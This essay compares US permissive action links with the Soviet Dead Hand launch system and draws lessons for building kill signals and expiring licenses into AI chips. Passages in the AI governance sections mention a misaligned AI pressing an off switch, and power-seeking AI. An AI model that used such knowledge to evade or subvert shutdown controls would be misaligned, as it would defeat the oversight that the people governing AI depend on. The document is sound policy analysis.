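# Permissive Action Links and the Soviet Dead Hand: Two Opposite Nuclear Control Designs and Their Lessons for Shutting Down AI Hardware

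## Two nuclear systems and what each does when no order arrives

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside or attached to a US nuclear weapon. It prevents the weapon from being armed until someone enters the correct code. Perimetr, better known in the West as the Dead Hand, is a Soviet and later Russian system for passing launch orders to missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Both are forms of use control, the devices and procedures that determine who can operate a weapon.

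If the people with authority over the weapons go silent, because they are dead or communications have failed, a weapon locked by a PAL stays inert. Perimetr also does nothing in peacetime, but once the leadership has switched it on in a crisis, its silence becomes one of the conditions for a launch. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a reserve command post must also confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. How much a human crew would then have left to decide is disputed.

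Anyone designing a stop mechanism for AI chips also has to decide what the hardware should do when no message arrives. Writers on AI policy have already cited the PAL as a precedent, though they have not always described it correctly.

### The always/never dilemma

Governments want two things from a nuclear weapon. In the words of the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, it must "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President", and it must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The department requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident such as a plane crash or a lightning strike, the limit is one in a million. These limits cover mishaps, while the PAL addresses the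 risk that someone deliberately sets off the weapon without permission.

Both demands are reasonable, but they conflict. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always-never dilemma and observe that many measures that serve one demand put the other at risk. If the code for a locked weapon is kept only in Washington, for example, a rogue officer cannot use the weapon, but neither can a loyal officer after Washington is destroyed. Storing the code at forty bases would keep the arsenal usable after the loss of the capital, but it would also give a thief forty places to try to steal it. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, strict civilian control, which can make the other two harder to reconcile. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) calls the tension the "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the weapons are ready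 for rapid use, yet no single person or mechanical fault must be able to cause their use.

The United States developed the PAL out of fear that its nuclear weapons might be used without authorization. In the early 1960s it kept weapons in allied countries under token guard. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes two resulting worries: a host country might seize the weapons in a crisis, or a hard-pressed American commander might use them after persuading himself that Washington would approve if it knew how bad things were. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, an account of the laboratory's documentary on weapons safety, describes the PAL as an engineered barrier against an unauthorized person who already has a weapon.

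Perimetr came out of the fear that a surprise strike might kill the leadership and leave the missiles intact, with nobody alive to order a launch. American planners had the same fear, and their answer was pre-delegation, in which the President authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach him. Bruce Blair (2014) writes that pre-delegation was anathema in the Soviet political culture of centralized control, and that the Soviets dug deep command bunkers and built the Dead Hand instead. PALs are also hard to reconcile with pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers point out that pre-delegation is meant to work when nobody can send orders or codes, so a commander who holds the authority must also hold everything needed to use it, including the codes.

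The Soviet Union, like the United States, took strict precautions against unauthorized launch. In peacetime, Podvig writes, the Soviet strategic forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. Their designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Perimetr was added to these safeguards and may even have had a calming effect. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, suggests that its most important audience was the Soviet Union's own generals, who had less reason to strike first or to fire on an uncertain warning if they trusted that retaliation would follow anyway.

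### Fail-safe, fail-deadly and the dead-man switch

A fail-safe system goes to its harmless state when it loses a part, a signal or its operator. US warheads contain a physical example called the weaklink, a component necessary for detonation. In a fire or crash, the weaklink fails before the barriers around the firing circuit do, so the damaged weapon cannot detonate.

A fail-deadly system defaults to the destructive response when it loses the signal or the operator. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) applies the term to the message the Soviet general staff used to activate the Dead Hand during an exercise in November 1984. The message carried part of the codes that normally kept lower echelons from launching. With it, a radio station near Moscow could form a launch order on its own if it lost contact with the general staff and its instruments detected nuclear explosions.

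A dead-man switch is a device that acts when an expected sign of human presence or approval stops arriving. A train driver, for example, keeps a foot on a pedal in the cab. If the driver collapses, the foot comes off and the brakes go on, because a stopped train is nearly always safer than one with nobody in charge. A hostage-taker can use the same kind of trigger to set off a bomb if his grip on a handle loosens. The term "dead-man switch" therefore describes only the trigger, and the result can be safe or deadly.

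Once active, Perimetr is a fail-deadly dead-man switch, with the added requirement that nuclear explosions have occurred. The PAL is fail-safe but isn't a dead-man switch, because the lock stays shut without a continuing signal, and nothing in the Department of Defense's definition makes an unlocked weapon relock when headquarters stops sending signals.

Both labels also depend on a judgment about which state is harmless. For a warhead in storage, that state is clearly one in which it can't detonate. For Soviet planners, an arsenal that did not launch after a first strike was the failure to prevent. The judgment is harder for computing hardware, because a data center that stops may have been doing work that people's safety depends on.

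### AI chips and two ways to stop them

AI accelerators are processors specialized for the arithmetic behind AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers link thousands or more of them into a single cluster to train a leading model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, because people can freely copy data, algorithms and trained models but not chips. Few companies can make the chips, either. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts one firm, ASML, that builds the machines for etching them, one firm, TSMC, that manufactures the vast majority of them, and a handful of designers including Nvidia, AMD and Google. This makes chips a possible emergency brake on AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a switch for emergencies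 such as a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons. A switch inside the chip could also work on stolen or smuggled hardware that regulators had lost track of.

AI hardware can be built to shut down in two basic ways. A kill signal is a command that stops hardware that would otherwise keep running. An expiring license is a signed permission that lets a chip run for a limited time or number of operations, after which the chip stops unless someone renews the permission. In one version that Sastry and colleagues describe, the chip carries a cryptographically signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews, and the chip stops or slows down if the certificate expires. Cutting the connection to a chip therefore prevents a shutdown by kill signal but eventually causes one under a license, which works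 like the dead-man pedal on a train.

### The PAL as a precedent for AI

Sastry and colleagues brought the PAL into this debate in February 2024. Their paper, written by nineteen people from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, discusses the PAL under a proposal for preventing risky training runs. Several parties, or a governing third party, would control a "start switch" for training runs by casting digital votes and vetoes. Modified chips would begin work only if every party had cryptographically signed the workload. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the signing rights.

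The paper presents shared control as a speculative idea that only extreme scenarios might justify. Sharing control makes it harder for a reckless actor to act alone, but it also gives great power to everyone with a veto, and the paper notes that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable progress elsewhere. Voters would also need to know what a training run involves, which may be commercially sensitive.

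Later work has not closed the gaps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open questions who should control an off switch, when they should press it, and how to keep hackers or a misaligned AI from pressing it first. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full-chip kill switch the bluntest mechanism available, too drastic for many threats and disruptive to other work on the same system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chips already in data centers will stay in use for a substantial period, outside any requirements for new chips.

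Sastry and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for shared control. They describe Permissive Action Links (PALs) as security systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon for possible use. This description is mostly wrong, and the error affects what the precedent can support.

The Department of Defense defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launching until a prescribed code or combination is inserted. The definition does not specify how many people must insert it. The same document covers that separately, under procedural security, with the two-person rule. Whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, at least two cleared people who understand the task must be present, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. The Air Force makes the same distinction, listing PALs as an example of mechanical systems and the two-person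 concept among measures that concern personnel. *Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes them differently, describing an American rule under which a warhead needs authorization, the right physical environment and a clear signal of intent before it will detonate. The code provides the authorization, and two missile officers signal intent by each turning a key.

A rule that several people must agree to a launch can also exist without a coded lock. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Soviet weapons had no equivalent of the PAL until much later, so B-59 relied on this procedure and Arkhipov's judgment to prevent the launch.

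A PAL can check only the code, so the number of people needed to arm a weapon depends on how the authorities hand out the codes and on who is watching. The Nuclear Weapon Archive does connect PALs to the rule that no single person may be able to arm a weapon, stating that a PAL needs two different codes, entered together or close together. Some early combination locks had four digits so that two people could each know half. From the late 1970s, as fear of a strike on the leadership grew, American planners also turned to schemes in which combinations of officeholders or field commanders could jointly arm a weapon. But an officer who is given both halves of a split code can open the lock alone, unless the entry points are too far apart for one person to use both.

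Only the President has the authority to order American nuclear use, and Sandia describes the PAL as a practical way to improve presidential control. Its purpose was to keep the decision in one person's hands, which is nearly the opposite of a scheme in which regulators and auditors each hold a veto. The chips in the multiparty proposal would themselves check for every signature, which the official definition of a PAL does not require. The two-person rule, the paired launch keys and the shared-control schemes are closer nuclear parallels for that part of the design. The PAL is still a precedent for hardware that stays inert, even in the wrong hands, until it receives the right code.

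## How a permissive action link works

By 1960 the United States had put nuclear weapons on aircraft and missiles operated by its European allies, though the weapons officially stayed in American custody. Late that year a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured fifteen weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, along with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Nuclear Command and Control* reprints a description of what the visitors saw in Germany and Turkey: an aircraft on the runway with working nuclear weapons aboard, a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and, as the only evidence of American control, an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

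Control over the missiles was not much firmer. According to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978), a launch took two keys, and the American warhead custodian held one while an officer of the allied missile unit held the other. American custody therefore "hung by the thin thread" of a single key. NATO's military headquarters in Europe had defined custody as enough American control that unauthorized access to a weapon would take an act of force, but it had not specified how much force. The congressional committee objected to these arrangements and regarded the custody as fictional.

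A change in weapon design had made theft more dangerous. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, recounts that crews of the earliest American bombers carried the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it on the way to the target. In 1957 the United States switched to weapons that left the factory complete and sealed, so anyone who took one had the nuclear material as well as the rest of the bomb.

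### From a laboratory memo to Kennedy's order

Nobody has settled who first thought of a coded lock. The Joint Committee claimed the idea, but Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* cites evidence that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had it in 1957 or 1958 but did not promote it. On January 5, 1961, the weapons laboratories sent a memo by Agnew on the need for such locks to Major General A. D. Starbird of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. An appendix set out the principles of a prototype.

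John F. Kennedy became President two weeks later, and his staff began looking for ways to tighten control. The *NSAM List*, an index of Kennedy's national security action memoranda, lists one from April 6, 1961, on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. In April 1962, Memorandum 143 allowed the Pentagon to send out more weapons for allied forces and directed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop permissive action links for those weapons as soon as practicable.

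On June 6, Kennedy went further, committing the government in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands or on its way there, for both American and allied forces. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, though *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to the crisis.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had laid the groundwork for the decision in a memo of May 29, which listed four things a lock might do. It might stop a single deranged person from using a weapon, meet the legal and political requirement of American control, or keep American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle. It might also make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it by force. Wiesner thought existing measures had already achieved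 the first aim, at least in part. The last was out of reach until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to get around the lock.

The documents don't strongly support how *Nuclear Command and Control* interprets this list. It argues that the White House worried most about a mad American officer, and told Congress that the aim was to protect the weapons from foreigners. But Wiesner ranked the aims by technical difficulty, and Memorandum 143 had specifically ordered links for the weapons meant for allies. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, by the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004), fits the record better in naming distrust of allies as the original motive. By June, though, the order covered American forces too, and Wiesner expected the locks to deter both American and allied troops.

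Wiesner offered Kennedy five programs of increasing size. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft standing alert, and would have cost $2.9 million and finished in June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered all American and allied weapons committed to NATO in Europe, including those in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Its price was about $23 million, and its target date was August 1964.

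That schedule depended on using equipment that already existed. Most aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. For bombs that could not easily take this lock, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, the commission proposed putting a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug and storing the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The program had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile that posed a separate problem because it was so small and likely to be so near the front.

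### From the code to the arming circuit

The prototype in the January 1961 memo had a connector and a decoder, joined by a cable. The connector was where a crew could reach it, for instance near an access door. The decoder was so deep inside the weapon that reaching it would mean taking the weapon apart.

The decoder controls a switch in the circuits that arm the weapon. The switch stays open, blocking the current, until the decoder receives the right code. A crew member enters the code at the connector, and the cable carries it to the decoder. If the code matches, the decoder closes the switch and completes the circuit. A locked weapon therefore stays locked if the code is lost or the cable is cut.

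Opening the lock only makes it possible to arm the weapon. The crew must still arm and deliver it, and separate safety devices check for both steps. The lock blocks an early step in this sequence because an armed weapon is dangerous in itself. If the lock blocked only the last step, the firing of the detonators, someone without the code could still arm the weapon.

On the first missile warheads, a crew opened the lock with a portable device that plugged into the weapon. The next version needed fewer wires, so engineers could run the connection to an aircraft's cockpit. A pilot could then take off with locked bombs and unlock them in flight after receiving the code by radio. This version also let crews check a code without using the weapon, relock the weapon, and change the code.

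A large arsenal is hard to run without relocking and rekeying. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains why. Technicians have to open weapons for maintenance, for example to replace a power supply, and may learn the code. If every weapon had the same code, one such leak would expose the whole arsenal. Using different codes for small batches limits the damage, but then a single order from the President has to be converted into many batch codes, quickly and without error. A technician who learns one weapon's code must also be unable to work out from it the code that opens them all. If a President releases codes in a crisis that then passes, many people know codes that still open live weapons, so somebody has to change the codes.

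The problem grew in the 1960s and 1970s, when American doctrine moved from one massive strike to measured responses. A President might want to unlock all nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else. Locks that accept several codes make this possible. For example, every shell in Germany might open on code X, and one unit's shells might also open on code Y, so that sending Y unlocks only that unit's shells.

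### The categories

American engineers labeled successive versions of the PAL with letters. The table below draws mainly on the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), Elliott, and a declassified list, the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975). Archivists filed the list under 1975, but it mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977, so the list was probably written later.

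| Type | Code | Codes per weapon | What it does or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits; accounts differ | One | Blocks a socket, a space or a circuit that arming requires |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | One | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; opens with a portable device; no limit on tries |
| Category B | 4 digits | One | Entry from the ground or the cockpit; code check, relocking and rekeying; limited tries on later models |
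| Category C | 6 digits | One | Limited tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several | Unlocking of selected groups; training codes; limited tries; disabling of the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Several | The functions of Category D with a longer code; at least partly electronic |

Four digits allow ten thousand possible codes, six allow a million, and twelve allow a trillion. Code lengths probably stopped growing at twelve digits because the weapons laboratories found that people could not manage longer codes under battlefield conditions.

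The larger change in the table is from a single code to several. The first Category D lock, made for the Lance battlefield missile, held six codes, any of which would open it. A training code lets a crew rehearse the whole procedure and get a realistic response from the weapon while it stays locked. Elliott also says Category D and F locks can disable a warhead, possibly by remote command. The Department of Defense treats this as a separate feature, a command disablement system that a person must trigger and that not every weapon has. Whether it counts as part of the PAL seems to depend on how one defines a PAL.

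Public lists of PAL categories skip from D to F, and many leave out Category C, which may be only a later model of B. How the decoders work inside is still secret. Outsiders' guesses include wiring that only the right code connects properly and encryption of information the weapon needs to function. After years of reading declassified papers, Bellovin concluded that he still knew nothing definite about the mechanism. The 1961 memo is solid evidence for the principle of a gap in the arming circuit, but it describes a prototype, and later designs may be very different.

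Accounts disagree about the kind of cryptography used. *Nuclear Command and Control* states that American systems now use public-key cryptography, in which one key locks and a different one unlocks, to stop technicians from working out the master code. Bellovin found no evidence of this in the PALs themselves and thought their codes were too short for any known public-key scheme. He reports that a public-key prototype was built in the late 1980s but never deployed. Both accounts could be right if the public-key part is in the equipment that distributes the codes rather than in the weapon.

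### Coded locks outside the warhead

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) classes PALs as features of the warhead and describes two other systems that belong to the aircraft, submarine or missile carrying it. The Code Enable System requires a code before the circuits that prepare bombs and cruise missiles for arming will work. The Positive Enable System requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch. Writers often blur this distinction by using "PAL" for any coded lock on a nuclear weapon.

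The B-1 bomber used both kinds of lock. Its crew could not reach the PALs from the cockpit, so ground staff had to unlock the bombs before takeoff. A coded switch in the aircraft then prevented the crew from releasing the bombs without a further code, which ground staff could withhold until the crew needed it.

A PAL stays with the weapon, so it can guard against a thief who removes the bomb from the aircraft, whereas a switch in the aircraft restrains only the crew. Long-range missiles in American silos were less likely to be stolen than bombs on a Turkish runway, and the government took longer to decide what the missiles needed. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on links for the Minuteman missile until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Minuteman eventually received locks, which Elliott calls PALs while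 admitting that their nature is unclear and that they fit none of the known categories.

Navy weapons at sea went without PALs for decades, even though Kennedy's order had included bombs on carriers in European waters. The Navy had good reasons. Thieves and invading armies have little chance of reaching a warhead on a submarine, and no foreign officers share custody of it. Getting a code to the crew is also hard. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and the very low frequencies that get through carry only a few bits per second. If a war destroyed the transmitters, a submarine that needed a code from shore might never receive it, and its missiles are meant to survive such a war. The Navy relied on procedure instead. Officers had to open separate safes for the authentication codes and the firing trigger, and most of the crew had to help bring the boat to the right depth and speed.

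Elliott wrote in 2005 that a submarine's crew could in theory conspire to launch its missiles, because the crew needed no code from outside. This was probably already out of date. Bellovin reports that the Navy had added a use control system to its submarine missiles by 1997, and the Department of Defense now states that crews need an authorization code from outside the submarine. The Navy accepted less assurance that the missiles would always work in return for more assurance that a crew could never fire them on its own.

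### Why the armed forces gave way, and how slowly

The armed forces resisted the locks at first. According to Bellovin, officers resented the idea that the country could not trust them, and they feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The fear about reliability was an example of the always/never dilemma.

Wiesner had tried to answer this objection in his memo to Kennedy. He argued that the locks were simple and would not make the weapons inherently less reliable. A weapon would fail only if the code did not arrive from headquarters, which he called a problem of communication and management. In the worst case, commanders could restore the readiness of 1962 by giving the code to the American custodian in the field. Doing so would also return control to its 1962 level, since the lock adds little once the custodian has the code.

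Soldiers had reason to worry more about the communication problem than Wiesner did. The congressional committee's own study warned that troops waiting for permission to use their tactical nuclear weapons could be overrun at the border by conventional forces. Another group of advisers feared that an attack might destroy the weapons in Europe before anyone could authorize their use.

The generals eventually accepted the locks because they eased a different military problem. Nuclear weapons stored together in a few depots are an attractive target. Dispersing them toward the front makes them harder to destroy but easier to capture. Bellovin writes that the locks let commanders place weapons near the front lines without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

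Kennedy had made a similar bargain in Memorandum 143, which allowed more weapons for allied forces but required locks on them. Elliott concludes that the locks made foreign deployment feel safe and also encouraged more of it. The memorandum partly supports this conclusion because it ties the two decisions together. But it doesn't show how many weapons would have stayed in the United States without the locks, and the Pentagon was pressing for wider deployment anyway.

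Installation took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no PALs. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission, which was in effect Agnew's advice to the sentry. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the program the government's top priority. In July 1964, a month before the target date, the deputy secretary of defense was still writing to the White House about a modified installation of the devices on various weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

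Ten years later, in 1974, the secretary of defense learned during a confrontation in the eastern Mediterranean that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. The details are unclear. In one version, two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, were in an armed conflict. In Bellovin's version, the army and air force of one of those countries confronted each other over the weapons. Either way, the situation was close to the danger that the congressional visitors had described in 1960 and that PALs were meant to deal with.

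The United States took about two more years to complete the deployment, though "complete" seems to have meant that each weapon in the program had some kind of lock. In 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended in 1962 as a stopgap until better hardware was ready. Elliott dates the real activation of the locks on the long-range Minuteman missiles at home to 1977, because Strategic Air Command had set their codes to all zeros until then.

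By 2005 the newer categories had replaced the older ones, at least on bombs and cruise missiles. In Elliott's survey of the stockpile that year, bombs for fighter-bombers, the aircraft that carry American nuclear weapons in Europe, had the twelve-digit Category F. Bombs and cruise missiles for long-range bombers had Category D, as did the Navy's nuclear cruise missile. Elliott listed the category for ballistic missile warheads as "unknown".

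The 2020 revision of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, the most recent official description, gives no categories or code lengths. It confirms that most modern PALs contain a switch that accepts several codes, and that crews of land-based missiles, submarines and strategic bombers all depend on a code from outside. It also states that not every weapon system has every use control feature. Sixty years after Kennedy's order, American use control still varies by weapon, depending on where each one goes and who might get hold of it.

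## How Perimetr works and what is disputed about it

A weapon that unlocks only with a code from headquarters cannot be fired once headquarters is gone. The Soviet military took up this problem after working to prevent unauthorized launches, according to Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who served from 1964 to 1990 on the General Staff, the military's highest body. He told an American interviewer in December 1992 that the military had then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, includes his interview and those of many other former Soviet officials.

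The planners had reason to doubt that a launch order would get through. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis that uses the same interviews, reports that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a former head of the science and technology committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces (the land-based missile service), calculated that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The forces' research institute estimated 10 percent.

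The fear of losing headquarters grew in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the Dead Hand, told Daily Kos (2009) that this was when Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could give an order. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, argued that the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

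### From the first message to the launch

Blair gave the best-known description of the launch sequence in October 1993. He based it on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

The sequence starts when the General Staff decides, in a crisis, to send its fail-deadly message, with part of the unlock codes, to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. Blair expected the message to go from the staff's underground war room in Moscow to a bunker at Chekhov, about 40 miles to the south. The message lets the station act alone but doesn't itself launch anything.

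Once the station has lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, its equipment transmits a complete launch order by low-frequency radio from a buried antenna. The order goes to sites as far as 600 miles away, where command rockets stand in silos or on mobile launchers. A command rocket records the order, launches automatically, and flies across the missile fields for about 30 minutes. Its radio transmitter broadcasts the order to the intercontinental missiles below, which launch without any action by their crews.

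The designers used rockets because an attack would probably wreck cables and ground transmitters. A command rocket only has to survive until it leaves its silo. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimeter, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. The United States had a similar set of rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but someone had to push a button to launch them.

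Perimetr was one of several backups. A Russian news report translated in the blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* describes it as part of a larger system called Link. Link also included a flying command post for the top leaders, which could trail an 8-kilometer antenna, and a second aircraft that relayed orders to distant regions and submarines. Another part was a mobile command rocket called Gorn, deployed with SS-20 missiles.

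Kataev described a different layout from Blair's. In his account, each command rocket stands near a cluster of missile silos, serves that cluster and has its own sensors. Once someone at the center lifts a block that normally prevents launch, the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear strike sets off the local rocket. Kataev did not mention lost communications as a condition. He added that the center could also launch the rockets by direct order if leaders had decided to retaliate but had too little time for the normal procedure. The rockets would therefore have been worth building even if no one trusted the sensors.

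When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the automatic part, Korobushin confirmed that it stays off in peacetime: "The system is not on." The wider command system also has two modes. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a high alert would probably move it from regular duty to combat mode, and the supreme commander could then use it to order a nuclear strike.

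### The test of November 13, 1984

On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Blair later learned that the first missile had transmitted the launch order for the second.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending its activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station in the Moscow district. The station then sent a launch order to an SS-20 serving as a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of a group of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to them from space. One SS-18 taking part in the exercise then left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

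This is good evidence that the relay worked. American sensors recorded both launches, and the timing fits Blair's explanation reasonably well, although 40 minutes is longer than the flight time he gives for a command rocket. The test is much weaker evidence about the trigger. It didn't include a nuclear explosion near Moscow to test the trigger's sensors, and Blair doesn't report what the people at the radio station had to do before the order went out.

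### How much of it was automatic

Blair wrote that "only a small team" had to be at the station to carry out certain mechanical procedures, and that the rest of the apparatus was totally automated. Four of the former officials Hines interviewed also discussed an automatic trigger. Some of them used "Dead Hand" to mean only the trigger, not the command rockets, which explains part of the confusion about what the Soviet Union built.

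| Witness and date | Position | Statement about an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 10, 1992 | First deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces for ten years, in charge of control systems | It is in place, and once it is on, nobody needs to push a button |
| Danilevich, December 14, 1992 | Adviser on doctrine and strategy to the chiefs of the General Staff | He first described such a system as built, then said the idea got no further because it could cause an accidental war |
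| Kataev, June 23, 1993 | Senior adviser in the Central Committee department for the defense industry | It is one of two ways to launch the command rockets |
| Viktor Surikov, September 11, 1993 | Deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, 1976–1992 | He and his staff designed it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it and it "was never realized" |

Korobushin's job gave him the best view of what equipment the rocket forces had. But Hines remembers him bringing up the system in anger, after the interviewer asked about Presidential Directive 59, an American strategy paper that suggested early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts. Korobushin replied that the directive would have been futile, because the Dead Hand would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead. He may have wanted to convince a former enemy that its plan would have failed,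 which would have given him a motive to make the system sound more complete than it was.

Kataev supports Korobushin's account, but he isn't an independent witness, because Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office and Kataev took part in it. Hines and colleagues tried to interview people alone so that they would not influence one another, but admit that they did not always succeed. Kataev's department also dealt with developing weapons and handing them over to the forces, and by his own account it left their use to the military. When Hines asked him whether the missiles were operational by 1981, he answered that they definitely were by the early 1980s. His answer refers to the command rockets and doesn't necessarily apply to the automatic trigger.

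Surikov, who knew the design at first hand, told Hines and colleagues that it used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it, but Akhromeev turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who told Hines that the system existed. Surikov's account is more believable because engineers don't usually gain by saying that their work came to nothing. But he worked for industry, and the military could have gone ahead later with another design without telling him.

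Surikov and Blair could both be right, given the dates. Hines and colleagues infer that Akhromeev rejected the design after he became chief of the General Staff on September 6, 1984. The test took place about two months after that appointment. The military could have refused Surikov's fully automatic trigger and still tested a version with a crew at the radio station, but this doesn't fit what Korobushin said.

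Danilevich's testimony is the hardest to use, because he contradicted himself within one interview. He first said the military had built a system in which, once seismic activity showed that a massive strike had landed, a missile would signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons. A few minutes later he said such automation was dangerous and that the idea "was not developed in practice". Soon after, he listed "the system of automatic missiles" among the ways to send a launch command. He may have meant that the rockets existed but the automatic trigger did not, though he never drew that distinction.

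Hines asked another general, Iurii Kirshin, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would be better informed about doctrine, such as first strikes and limited strikes. Kirshin chose Danilevich, because the rocket forces did not see the most sensitive war plans. But Korobushin's experience seems at least as relevant as Danilevich's to questions about the equipment in a command bunker.

Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets by the mid-to-late 1970s. He thought the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly prototype tests, but found it unclear whether it was ever fully deployed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, also leave the question open. They note that Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga both believed the system entered service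 with an automatic trigger, and warn that memories fade and people recall selectively.

Other writers, including Hoffman and Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who wrote a book on nuclear command, say that duty officers would make the final decision. Barrett, who cites both, describes an operator in a hardened underground facility, possibly a defense official who moved there when the crisis began. This operator would know little beyond what the system displayed. In Barrett's hypothetical scenario, the official feels the blast, sees that the links to headquarters are dead, and has about an hour in which he can launch, with no way to find out more.

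Barrett and Blair agree that people staff the bunker but differ on what those people are there to do. A team that carries out "mechanical procedures" could physically refuse, but its orders may not allow it to act on doubts. An officer with discretion could decide that the explosion was an accident or a terrorist attack. Only the crew's orders and training could settle which description is right, and these are still secret. The testimony is strongest for the command rockets, fairly good for a crew, and weakest for a system that could start a nuclear war with no one present.

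### Restraint at home and secrecy abroad

The argument that Perimetr was meant to calm Soviet commanders depends on how little time the leadership had to decide. Korobushin said that satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but that commanders did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order then took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. Leaders therefore had a little over ten minutes to decide, using instruments that could be wrong. Danilevich recalled that officers worried about false warnings from flocks of geese.

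A leader who expects to lose his missiles or his life in a first strike is under pressure to launch before the warheads arrive. Perimetr let him activate the system and wait instead of deciding on the basis of radar alone. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and so no launch, but if it was true, retaliation would follow even if he was dead.

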